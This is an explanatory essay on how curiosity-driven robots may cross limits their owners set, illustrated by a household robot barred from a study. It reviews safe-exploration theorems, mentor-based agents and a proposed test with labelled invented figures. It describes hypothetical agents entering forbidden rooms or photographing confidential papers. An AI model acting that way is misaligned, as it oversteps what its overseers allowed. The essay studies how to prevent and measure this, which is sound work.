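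Most of this guidance shows a robot what to try, not what to avoid. Once the robot goes back to setting its own goals, it has no reason to treat a room as forbidden just because nobody demonstrated it. Teachers can also reward and scold, but *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* notes that people's rewards tend to be biased towards the positive and to anticipate the robot's next action. If a family praises its robot more readily than it scolds it, feedback alone may convey a ban only weakly.

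Demonstrations can work against a ban. If someone shows the robot how to take a book from the study shelf, the method records getting a book from that shelf as a goal, and the robot may later practise this alone.

### Guidance by a purpose

More recent robots can take guidance in words. Cartoni and colleagues put the Purpose framework into practice by having a user tell a simulated robot arm which kind of object to learn about, for example "Learn to manipulate blue objects". An object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model picks out the relevant items. The arm then starts near one of them and explores for a reward with three equal parts: novelty, being within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and lifting it at least 5 centimetres.

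The table held two boxes and three cubes, one red, one green and one blue. The purpose concerned either the blue or the green cube. After exploring, the arm was given 24 goals, each shown as a picture. Some required only a certain posture, and others required the arm to reach for the blue or green cube, push it or put it in a box.

The focused arm did much better than two unfocused ones on goals involving the cube it had been told about, but somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube. It learned to put the first cube in a box, which the unfocused arms hadn't begun to learn. All the arms performed about equally well on the posture goals.

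The reward for lifting gave the focused arm a head start on boxing the cube, so the result doesn't show that naming a purpose is enough on its own. But the arm also got better at pushing, which had no reward of its own. One of the unfocused arms had nine training runs, and every other condition had only three. The experiments didn't use a physical robot.

The purpose made some objects more attractive without forbidding the rest. The focused arm could still play with the red cube, and its reward for novelty would sometimes give it a reason to. The Purpose framework can also include things to avoid, but this experiment didn't have any. A household robot told to "learn to tidy toys" would probably spend less time in the study, unless there were toys there.

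### Useful and wasted experience

Whether a limit harms learning depends on what the agent would have done without it. The hand that avoided all contact lost the experience it needed to press the block. The four-legged robot's limit mostly prevented hopeless attempts to reach distant places, which left more time for goals it could achieve. The same limit can both help and harm learning. Cartoni and colleagues' arm gained skill with one cube partly by giving up practice with another, which is worthwhile only if the user never asks it to work with the other cube.

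Suppose the household robot has 100 hours to explore. Without limits, it would spend 30 hours watching a flickering television, 20 in the study and 50 learning things in the permitted rooms. The robot learns nothing from the television, so switching it off frees 30 hours with no loss. Closing the study frees 20 hours but may also remove some useful practice. If half of what the robot learns from the study's drawers and lamps would help it elsewhere, closing the study loses the equivalent of 10 hours of useful learning.

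The robot still gains overall if it has plenty left to learn in the permitted rooms, because it can use all 20 hours there. If it has already mastered those rooms, the extra time has no value, and the robot loses the full value of the 10 hours to the ban. With a novelty bonus, the study also attracts the robot most at this point. The family can reduce both the attraction and the loss by giving the robot new things to learn in the permitted rooms.

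But a limit that helps the robot learn may not keep it out of the study. If the charging station is beside the study door, a robot that starts with nearby goals would explore the study before the kitchen. The study may also be an excellent place to learn, because its furniture responds predictably and its drawers vary in how hard they are to open. A designer who wanted only to speed up learning would have good reason to let the robot into the study and keep it away from the television.

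The family may want the reverse. They may not mind the robot watching television all afternoon, but keep the study closed even if the robot learns less. Their ban therefore has to be a separate rule that applies regardless of the robot's progress.

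## What has been proved about safe exploration and complete learning

Experiments with penalties and cost ceilings show how particular agents behaved, whereas a proof can cover every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents nobody has built. The proofs about safe exploration seem to disagree, however. Under one theorem, a robot that is certain to learn the best behaviour in any world will eventually enter the closed study, unless entry becomes impossible. Other theorems guarantee that a robot can learn almost everything useful while always staying within a limit.

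### Why a complete learner tries everything

The first theorem comes from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Cohen, Catt and Hutter allow the world to be any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It may contain traps, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world,

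V* − V → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1.

V is the agent's expected discounted reward from its current position, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same position. An agent at the bottom of a pit can therefore be optimal if it does as well as any policy could from there. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to make the gap between V* and V, averaged over time, shrink to zero.

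They also assume that, in the actual world, no course of action has a value that gets arbitrarily close to 1 (the "No Heaven" assumption). Given this, they prove that, with probability 1, any event will either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The title refers to the event "the agent is destroyed". An agent that can no longer get itself destroyed has usually lost most of its other abilities too.

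The proof depends on showing that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the household robot opens the study door seven times and never again, though it often passes the door. Now suppose there is a second world, identical to the first except that the eighth opening brings maximum reward forever. Everything the robot has experienced fits both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it keeps passing up perfect reward, so it never becomes optimal there. But by assumption it becomes optimal in every computable world, so it can't have stopped at seven. The same reasoning rules out stopping at any other number. The No Heaven assumption matters because a robot already getting nearly perfect reward would lose almost nothing by ignoring the door.

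Repeated attempts eventually succeed if each has at least a fixed probability ε of causing the event, because the chance that n attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, that bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500.

If the event is "the robot enters the study", a penalty can't prevent it, because the robot can't rule out that the eighth entry will be wonderful, however bad the first seven were. A lock that fails once in a million attempts doesn't prevent it either. The family needs a barrier that makes entry impossible, or a robot that can't open doors.

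However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. The robot may try the door less and less often, and the theorem would still hold if it first entered after ten thousand years, when the family could no longer be affected. The result also doesn't depend on an intrinsic reward. Of the three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal, BayesExp and Inq explore to gain information, but the third, Thompson sampling, picks a possible world at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. All three have to try everything, so removing a curiosity reward wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from exploring.

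Giving up the guarantee would remove the need to keep testing every action forever. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe an agent that weighs what it expects to gain by exploring against what it expects to lose. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until an unknown time and 1 from then on, or else never gives a reward. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.59 compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and may miss the higher reward.

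### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose a less ambitious agent, Mentee, which never explores on its own. At each step it either takes the action it currently expects to bring the most reward or lets a mentor choose. The mentor could be a person or a trusted existing program. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot by doing so, about either the world or the mentor's behaviour. The information gain that drives a curious robot towards the study would instead prompt Mentee to ask for help.

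They prove that the probability of Mentee asking its mentor falls to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor. Asking becomes rare because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so has a limited amount to learn. The mentor only has to be one that wouldn't carry out a dangerous sequence of actions. It doesn't have to recognise every such sequence, which may be too complicated to spot.

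They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells. Some cells dispensed rewards, and each had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took 30 points from the agent at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

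Mentee is safe in this sense only when it explores. When it acts for itself, it can still generalise badly. For example, a robot of this kind that has watched its mentor fetch books from the living room may decide that the study is a good place to look for more, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

### Exploring under a cost limit

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, reach a much more encouraging result. They study reward-free exploration, a formal version of exploring first and working later. The agent makes repeated attempts of fixed length from the same starting point and sees no rewards. Afterwards, it must produce a nearly optimal policy for any reward function it is given, without exploring further.

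Their method, SWEET, also has to respect a limit while it explores. The agent knows what each action costs in each state, and its expected total cost per attempt must not exceed a number d. Total cost lies between 0 and 1. Two other quantities matter:

- The agent starts with a safe baseline policy, whose expected cost is below d by at least a known amount κ.
- The safety margin Δ is the difference between d and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

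Huang, Yang and Liang note that an agent with no prior information can't avoid violations, because it doesn't yet know where its actions lead.

In the version for a finite list of states, SWEET runs only the baseline until it has good enough data on it. It then considers a policy safe if

estimated cost + possible error in the estimate ≤ d.

Suppose d is 0.2 and κ is 0.1. SWEET considers other policies once the baseline's total drops below d − κ/2, or 0.15. A policy with an estimated cost of 0.12 and a possible error of 0.07 then qualifies, because its total of 0.19 is below 0.2. One with an estimated cost of 0.05 and a possible error of 0.2 has a total of 0.25 and doesn't qualify, although it may well be safer. SWEET runs the policy it is most uncertain about, using a novelty bonus that shrinks as 1/N with the number of visits and applies only among the policies judged safe.

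Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of attempts needed without a limit is at most HS²A/ε². Here H is the length of an attempt, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted shortfall from the best policy. If the limit applies only during exploration, the number becomes

(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²).

Safety requires "nearly" nothing extra in the sense that halving ε still roughly quadruples the number once ε is small, and larger worlds add to it just as they did before.

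But the phrase leaves out the effect of the margin, Δ. Suppose an attempt has a cost of 1 if the robot enters the study and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of entry, and a limit of 0.01 allows one entry per hundred attempts on average. The robot can stay out completely, so Δ is 0.01 and the factor 1/Δ² is 10,000. With a limit of zero, Δ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. These are upper bounds, so a robot might need fewer attempts in practice, but the family shouldn't expect a strict ban to require almost no extra attempts.

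The small allowance also lets SWEET learn about policies whose expected cost would exceed the limit if it ran them every time. It can mix such a policy with the baseline, in effect using it in a small share of attempts. Huang, Yang and Liang prove that low uncertainty about these mixtures implies low uncertainty about the policy itself. So if the later tasks could involve the study, the robot may learn about it by going in occasionally. These entries can be compatible with the paper's "zero constraint violation", which means only that the expected cost never exceeds the limit.

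*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related guarantee. The agent may exceed its limit by a bounded total amount during an initial estimation stage, but every policy it runs while exploring after that is safe. This would suit a limit on electricity use better than a ban on reading confidential papers, because the agent may already have read the papers in the first stage.

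### Keeping enough budget to turn back

SWEET's guarantees cover finite lists of states and certain worlds with a simple mathematical structure. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, a method from January 2026 for robots with continuous positions and movements. It also starts with a safe baseline policy, but it can switch to the baseline in the middle of an attempt. The exploring policy keeps control only while

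cost so far + pessimistic future cost < d.

The future cost is what the robot would incur by taking the proposed action now and following the baseline afterwards. The estimate is pessimistic because SOOPER adds a charge wherever its world model is uncertain. It also discounts later costs, which the example below ignores. Suppose the budget d is 5:

| Moment | Cost so far | Predicted future cost | Charge for uncertainty | Total | Policy in control |
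| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in an attempt | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | Exploring policy |
| A little later | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 | Baseline |
| Same point, after more learning | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 4.6 | Exploring policy |

The robot acts like a driver who turns back while there is still enough fuel to get home. As its world model improves, the penalty for uncertainty falls and the robot can safely go further.

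SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the world model, where an imagined attempt ends as soon as the baseline would take over. The policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned, so it learns to avoid triggering the baseline when it can do better safely. It also gets an intrinsic reward for visiting places where the model's predictions are uncertain. In a pole swing-up test, the robot missed safe options when the intrinsic reward was too small and wasted time exploring when it was too large.

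The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every attempt. It also proves that the average shortfall from the best policy within the budget shrinks towards zero if the world is regular enough to learn from limited data. The proofs assume that small changes in position or action have small effects on movement, reward and cost, that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable, and that the robot starts afresh after each attempt.

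In five simulated tasks, SOOPER used baselines trained under slightly wrong physics while it learned under the correct physics. Its cost, averaged over 128 attempts, stayed within budget in all five, and it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within budget. In another test, the baseline also sped up learning. A method that braked when in danger stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose baseline could already do an easier version of the task.

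The researchers also trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER ended up earning about twice as much reward as the baseline and stayed within its safety limit throughout. Harder collisions with the tyres counted towards that limit, and each step outside a rectangular area added 1. The penalty for leaving the area is similar to the family's ban.

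The intrinsic reward may not be essential. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require each policy to satisfy the limit in several sampled versions of the world at once, and drive exploration with a constraint on uncertainty instead of a bonus. They report safe and efficient learning on a real robot.

### Why the results are compatible

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, that it knows something in advance, or that it can ask for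 help.

| Result | Kind of world | Available at the start | What the agent must achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter | Any computable world, no restarts | Nothing that rules out a computable world | The best possible reward from wherever it ends up |
| Mentee | Same | A mentor to ask | At least the mentor's reward |
| SWEET | Finite or simply structured, with restarts | Costs, a limit and a safe baseline | A nearly optimal policy for any later task |
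| SOOPER | Smooth, with restarts | A budget and a safe baseline | The best reward available within the budget |

The asymptotically optimal robot has to enter the study because of the imaginary world with a heaven behind the door. SOOPER is compared only with policies that stay within its budget, so it can ignore that heaven if reaching it would break the budget. SWEET may have to find out what is in the study, but its worlds are simple enough that a limited number of visits settles the question, since the rules can't change between visits.

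Restarts also prevent permanent traps. If a robot begins each attempt in the same place, a bad attempt doesn't affect later ones. A family could do something similar by returning the robot to its charging station every night, but this restores only the robot's position. If the robot has photographed the papers and sent the pictures somewhere, returning it to the station doesn't undo that.

### Coded limits and inferred limits

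If the family's installer codes the ban as a cost, the robot has a definition of what the limit covers, and a safe baseline is easy to find because the robot can stay in the kitchen. The assumptions about the allowance and the smoothness fit badly. SWEET needs a limit above zero, and both methods control an average. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* lists guarantees about particular states as an open problem, and "never be in the study" requires such a guarantee.

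SOOPER's proof also requires the cost to change gradually, but the cost of breaking a ban jumps at the threshold. The installer could make the cost rise from 0 to 1 over the last 20 centimetres of the hall, but then entering that strip would also incur a cost. An abrupt cost may do no harm in practice. The race car's cost for leaving its area was abrupt, and the car stayed within its budget, though the proof doesn't strictly cover this case.

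More assumptions fail if the robot has to work out the limit. If the family said "stay out of the study", the robot must decide whether that includes the balcony beyond it, or a box of the same papers that someone has moved to the living room. SOOPER can learn an unknown cost function and add a penalty where it is unsure, but only if the cost is smooth and the robot judges its uncertainty correctly, because a robot that is confidently wrong about the balcony will add no penalty.

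An agent can instead ask a mentor for help, but this has its own requirements. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to face catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's way of acting is learnable. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask whenever its situation is too different from those it has already asked about. They prove that its average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero, even in worlds where some mistakes are permanent.

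That proof assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a program that compares only sizes will wrongly treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as alike. A robot that compares positions would make the same mistake at the study door, where a few centimetres separate a permitted place from a forbidden one. To avoid this, the robot needs a description of the house that places the two sides of the threshold far apart, but such a description already contains much of what the robot was supposed to infer.

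The number of questions may also be impractical. The bound grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features describing a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one feature and more than 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a guarantee that does not require defining the limit. Their agent considers the most probable models of the world that together cover, say, 95% of its beliefs. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models, or asks a mentor. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, as long as its models are rich enough to represent the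 event.

The proof reverses the imaginary heaven argument. For any event that has never happened, some model agrees with all past experience but predicts zero reward forever once the event occurs. A pessimistic learner avoids the event because that model might be right, whereas an optimal learner has to test whether the imaginary heaven exists. If the robot is pessimistic and nobody has ever taken it into the study, it will probably stay out, even if nobody has mentioned the study.

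Like an agent that gives novelty a negative value, this robot would depend on its mentor for anything new. The full calculation also takes too much computation to run except with very simple models. In addition, the protection covers only unprecedented actions. If a family member steers the robot into the study once to carry a heavy box, entering the study is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot won't go back alone.

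## How developmental robotics would measure unsanctioned exploration

A proof protects the family only if its assumptions hold in their house, which they can't easily check. A test would show them what the robot does. For more than twenty years, developmental roboticists have recorded how curious robots behave, but to find out whether the robots were learning. Most of their measures would either miss the robot's entry into the family's closed study or count it as an achievement.

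### What the usual measures miss

Researchers often measure how a robot divides its time, such as the share of bites and bashes in the Playground Experiment. For the household robot, they could record the share of time it spends in each room. But a ten-second visit to the study, long enough to photograph a page, takes up only 0.003% of a 100-hour exploration, so they would also have to count how many times the robot enters each room.

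Progress curves plot the robot's prediction error or success rate in each activity over time, to show whether it learned from what it was doing. But a flat curve for the study could mean either that the robot never went in or that it went in often and learned nothing.

A robot can increase its coverage by entering forbidden rooms. If one room in a five-room house is forbidden, a robot that enters every room covers 100% of the rooms, while one that obeys the ban can cover only 80%. Researchers can fix this by calculating coverage for the permitted rooms only. They could also compare discoveries with harm, as Mantiuk and colleagues did with their ratio of new states to deaths, but a visit to a harmless forbidden room wouldn't lower that ratio unless someone counted the visit as a harm.

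Coded records of behaviour come closer to what the family needs. Researchers who study animals compile an ethogram, a list of defined behaviours, and mark when each one occurs. Cloos and colleagues did this for their island agents by watching replays to draw up a fixed list of activities, then having a language model label the transcripts. They also mapped where each agent had been, which provided a check on the agents' own notes. A record like this can show what a robot was doing just before it crossed a limit. But a fixed list can hide behaviour nobody anticipated. If it has no entry for looking through an open door, the labeller has to label that as something else.

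### Skill at tasks set afterwards

The REAL competition, whose first edition Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues (2020) describe in *REAL-2019*, measures what free exploration was good for. In the later benchmark, the score for each of the 50 tasks is

score = Σ e^(−cd),

where d is an object's final distance from its target, c is about 13.9 per metre and the sum runs over the objects. With one object, the maximum is 1.

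Cartoni and colleagues tested several versions of their robot 30 times each. Some versions controlled the arm with a ready-made sweeping movement, which made it easier to hit the object, while others had to set every joint angle. These are the average scores with one object:

| What the robot worked with | Random actions in the test | Random exploration, then planning | Curious exploration, then planning |
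| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object positions, ready-made sweep | 0.021 | 0.216 | not reported |
| Camera images, ready-made sweep | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Camera images, joint angles | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

The curious version used a neural network to predict whether an action would change the scene. Before each move, it generated up to 1,000 random actions and carried out the first one that the network predicted would change the scene. This should help, because only about one random sweep in six moved the object by more than a centimetre.

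But curiosity added only 0.012 to the score with sweeps and 0.010 with joint angles. If the runs were independent, these gains are 1.4 and 1.1 times their standard errors, so chance could explain them. Most of the improvement over random actions came from planning with experience that the robot had collected at random. The robot made about 15,000 moves, but Cartoni and colleagues say that after 2,000 it already controlled the object well, so there may have been little left for better exploration to improve.

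Experiments that measure how much a ban on exploration reduces a robot's skill need tasks hard enough for a curious robot to do clearly better than an incurious one. If curiosity barely improves the robot's skill, restricting it can't reduce that skill much either, and the ban will seem nearly harmless whatever its real effect.

Baldassarre and colleagues average a robot's score over all the tasks a user might set in an environment. If some of those tasks involve the study, a robot that obeys the ban will score lower for obeying it, so the family should draw the tasks only from the permitted rooms.

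### Children, adults and agents in the same game

Researchers can also calculate how closely a robot's behaviour matches a particular kind of curiosity without knowing what its reward was. In the 2026 journal version of *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan and colleagues did this for people and artificial agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. Players can gather food, make tools and fight monsters, but nobody tells them to. The study compared 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who all played for up to 20 minutes, with agents that trained for a million steps.

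There were 13 copies of each learning agent. One, NovelD, earned a large intrinsic reward at the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations. Another, APT, earned intrinsic reward for spreading its visits over many states. A third earned an extrinsic reward for reaching the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe. A fourth agent acted at random but did nothing on 47.5% of its steps, so that it acted about as often as the people did.

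The researchers measured three things. Entropy was

−Σ p(s) log p(s),

where p(s) is the share of time the player spent in state s. Information gain in one attempt at the game was

Σ [log(1 + N_after) − log(1 + N_before)] / number of actions,

where N counts how often the player had taken a particular action in a particular state by the end of this attempt (N_after) and of the previous one (N_before). Under this formula, trying something once adds 0.69 and trying it again adds 0.41. It measures how new the player's actions were, as a stand-in for what the player learned. For empowerment, the researchers used the outcomes each player had experienced and added up the values for all states.

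Adults explored further than the intrinsically motivated agents on every score, and scored higher than every trained agent on entropy, information gain and empowerment. NovelD agents did about as well as the children but covered less of the map. Adults who scored higher on any of the three measures tended to reach more milestones. For children, this was true of entropy and empowerment but not of information gain, perhaps because the children tried many actions that had no effect.

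These are correlations in small groups, so they don't show that people were pursuing any of the three. Someone who plays more energetically could score higher on everything. Adults also took about twice as many actions as children, on average.

The APT agents had an intrinsic reward based on entropy, but their measured entropy was lower than that of the other learning agents. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward used the agent's detailed inputs, whereas the researchers calculated entropy from a simpler description of what the player was facing, what it was carrying and whether its health or supplies had just improved. An agent can earn a lot of intrinsic reward for variation that an observer's measure leaves out.

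The simpler description also left out movement. This made sense for Crafter, because the researchers wanted to focus on attempts to influence the world. In a house, leaving out movement could hide the event that matters, because the three measures might not detect a robot that rolled into the study and looked around.

Even if the description includes rooms, the measures don't distinguish permitted rooms from forbidden ones. A robot that divides its time evenly among four permitted rooms has an entropy of 2 bits. If it adds the forbidden study and divides its time evenly among all five, its entropy rises to 2.32 bits. The Crafter paper offers no measure of obedience because none of the players had to avoid anything.

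### The forbidden toy

Child psychologists have a procedure for this. Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, left children alone with an attractive toy they weren't allowed to touch. The 22 children were about four years old and attended a preschool at Harvard.

Each child first saw five toys, including a battery-powered tank and a fire engine. The experimenter ranked them by offering two at a time and asking which one the child would rather play with. He then put the child's second favourite on a table and told the child not to play with it. In one version he made a mild threat, saying he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the other he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back. He left the room for ten minutes and watched through a one-way mirror, then returned and repeated the ranking.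 Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart.

None of the children played with the forbidden toy, though one or two touched it. The rankings changed, however:

| Condition | Children who ranked the toy higher | No change | Lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Toy taken away, no threat | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Aronson and Carlsmith were testing a theory that people who give something up for little reason persuade themselves that they never wanted it much. The results for the mild threat fit this theory, but the theory gives no reason to expect the same of a robot. With the rewards and penalties described so far, a weaker penalty makes entry more attractive.

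The last row is more relevant to curiosity. Several weeks later, the experimenter repeated the procedure with half of the children, but took the toy with him instead of forbidding it. Most of them then ranked it higher, much as they had after the severe threat. Aronson and Carlsmith suggest that the children may have grown tired of the other four toys, which made the missing one more attractive by comparison. This resembles the argument that a forbidden room gains appeal as the permitted rooms become familiar. They also suggest that the experimenter may have made the toy more attractive just by drawing attention to it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The children had also already played with the toy, whereas the robot has never entered the study.

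The procedure shows why it's useful to measure attraction separately from crossing. If the researchers had only counted the children who played with the toy, all the conditions would have looked the same.

A child may also leave a toy alone because it isn't interesting, and later versions for infants account for this. In *The Role of Inhibitory Control, Attention and Vocabulary in Physical Aggression Trajectories*, mothers told their 12-month-olds not to touch a toy with lights and sounds, and researchers coded two minutes of video in five-second segments. They divided the number of segments in which the infant looked at the toy without touching it by the number in which the infant paid any attention to it, so ignoring the toy didn't count as obedience.

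*Development of directed global inhibition, competitive inhibition and behavioural inhibition* describes a different check. An experimenter put a glittering wand within an infant's reach and told the infant not to touch it, then after 30 seconds said that touching it was fine. If the infant still leaves the wand alone, the earlier restraint may have been a lack of interest.

### Two matched rooms and a coin toss

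The following test is a proposal built from these parts, not an established procedure. It measures whether curiosity leads a robot into a forbidden room and what the robot fails to learn elsewhere when it stays out.

1. **Match two rooms.** Researchers furnish two closed rooms so that they are equally easy to learn and equally far from the charging station. One might have green drawers and the other blue ones that open in the same number of ways. Pilot robots with access to both should learn them at the same speed and enter them equally often.
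2. **Toss a coin for each robot.** The coin decides which of the two rooms is forbidden. The other, its twin, stays permitted, as do a kitchen, a hall and a living room. Any remaining difference between the two rooms then affects all the groups equally, on average.
3. **Let the robot explore.** It has 100 hours and no task. Researchers record its position, every door it touches and everything its camera can see. They close the doors again after each visit, since a door left open makes the next entry easier.
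4. **Test its skill.** The robot then gets tasks that it hasn't seen before, all in the permitted rooms, with a score like the one in the REAL competition.

The robots differ in their intrinsic reward, which can be novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment. A comparison group has no intrinsic reward from the start of learning, as the definition of a curiosity-driven crossing requires. All the robots have the same body, learning program, starting estimates and rate of random action.

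Another group of robots travels to random points on the floor plan until each has covered the same distance as a curious partner. This group shows how often a robot would enter the room just because it was moving around the house. Matching the number of movements, as Lidayan and colleagues did, isn't enough in a house, because a robot can make thousands of random movements without getting far from its charging station.

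In each of the seven groups, half the robots have the limit. The limit is a penalty for each entry, which the researchers record separately from reward. They give these robots the rule in advance, including the threshold's exact position, so that the robots don't have to break the rule to discover it. The researchers also toss a coin for each robot without the limit, but that robot may use both rooms. Its toss only determines which room's entries the researchers count and which rooms they use for the tasks.

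Two more variations separate explanations that the forbidden-toy experiment couldn't tell apart. For some robots, researchers lock the forbidden room from the start, much as Aronson and Carlsmith took the toy away. For others, they put new objects in the permitted rooms every day so that those rooms never become fully familiar.

### Four things to calculate

Let X be the average number of times a robot enters the chosen room, and let r stand for its intrinsic reward. The first quantity is the number of crossings that the intrinsic reward adds:

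excess crossing = X(r, with limit) − X(none, with limit).

Compliance compares the same kind of robot with and without the limit:

compliance = 1 − X(r, with limit) / X(r, without limit).

Compliance is 1 if the robot never crosses the limit and 0 if the limit makes no difference. A negative value means the robot enters more often when entry is forbidden. If robots without the limit never enter either, compliance is undefined, just as an infant who ignores a toy hasn't shown that it would obey an instruction not to touch it.

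The third quantity tests whether the forbidden room becomes more attractive as the permitted rooms grow familiar. After a robot's first entry, the forbidden room is becoming familiar too, so only first entries are useful here. Let q be the share of robots still outside at the start of a period that enter during it. Then

familiarity effect = (q_late − q_early, unchanged rooms) − (q_late − q_early, refreshed rooms).

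The refreshed rooms are necessary because things other than familiarity also change over time. For example, a robot may get better at opening doors, which would increase late entries even if familiarity had no effect.

Finally, let S be the average score on tasks in the permitted rooms. The share of skill lost to the limit is

learning cost = 1 − S(r, with limit) / S(r, without limit).

This value can be negative if a robot that stays out of the forbidden room uses the time to practise elsewhere. Researchers should interpret it alongside the skill of the robots without an intrinsic reward, because a robot that learned nothing from curiosity has no skill from it to lose.

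### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose each group has 40 robots and the penalty for entering is 0.5.

| Robot | Entries without limit | Entries with limit | Excess crossing | Compliance | Skill without limit | Skill with limit | Learning cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 12 | 3 | 2.5 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 5% |
| Learning progress | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0% |
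| No intrinsic reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Random movement | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0% |

Without the limit, the novelty robots enter the room 12 times, compared with 5 times for robots that cover the same distance at random. Novelty therefore seems to attract them to the room, beyond making them move around more. With the limit, they enter 3 times, so the penalty works to some extent, but they still make 2.5 more entries than robots without curiosity.

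The random movers don't choose their destinations by reward, so a penalty can't affect them. They are a useful benchmark when entry carries no penalty, but their compliance of 0% is not evidence about curiosity. The robots with no intrinsic reward have a compliance of only 50%, even though they make the fewest entries of any group. They rarely go anywhere, so that percentage is calculated from just 40 entries without the limit and 20 with it. Compliance alone is therefore a misleading measure of which robot is safest.

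Suppose 4 of the 40 novelty robots with the limit make their first entry in the first 25 hours. By hour 75, 24 robots have still not entered, and 9 of those enter in the last 25 hours, so the share rises from 10% to 37.5%. When researchers refresh the permitted rooms, 4 of 40 robots enter in the first 25 hours and 3 of the remaining 30 enter in the last 25, so the share stays at 10%. The familiarity effect is therefore 27.5 percentage points. Giving the robot new things to do in the permitted rooms would then be a practical way to reduce entries.

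A single penalty doesn't show whether curiosity and the limit really conflict, since the designer could have picked a better one. Researchers should repeat the test with several:

| Penalty | Novelty: entries | Novelty: learning cost | Learning progress: entries | Learning progress: learning cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 0% | 10 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 7 | 1% | 4 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5% | 1 | 0% |
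| 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.2 | 3% |
| 2 | 0 | 55% | 0 | 5% |
| Room locked | 0 | 4% | 0 | 4% |

They can plot these results with the reduction in learning on the horizontal axis and entries on the vertical axis. Each reward has its own curve, and the ideal is the point where both values are zero. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing rows because the rewards have different units, so a penalty of 0.5 may be large relative to one reward and small relative to another. In this example, when learning falls by 5%, the novelty robot makes 3 entries and the learning-progress robot makes none.

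When the room is locked, the novelty robot loses only 4% of its skill in the permitted rooms, but with a penalty of 2 it loses 55%. Most of the larger loss must therefore come from a side effect of the penalty rather than from losing access to the room. The robot may have become reluctant to open doors in general, much as the robot hand in an earlier experiment stopped touching the block. If so, the family should use a lock or a filter on the robot's actions, and they would have no reason to give up on curiosity.

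### Did the robot know the rule?

A robot that enters the forbidden room may not have recognized that the limit applied there. Comparing its visits to that room and the permitted twin helps test this. The two rooms are equally attractive apart from the ban, so a robot unaffected by the limit should enter each about equally often. If the novelty robot enters the forbidden room 3 times and the twin 12 times, only 20% of its entries are forbidden, so the limit has clearly influenced its choices. When it does enter the forbidden room, the attraction has probably outweighed the penalty.

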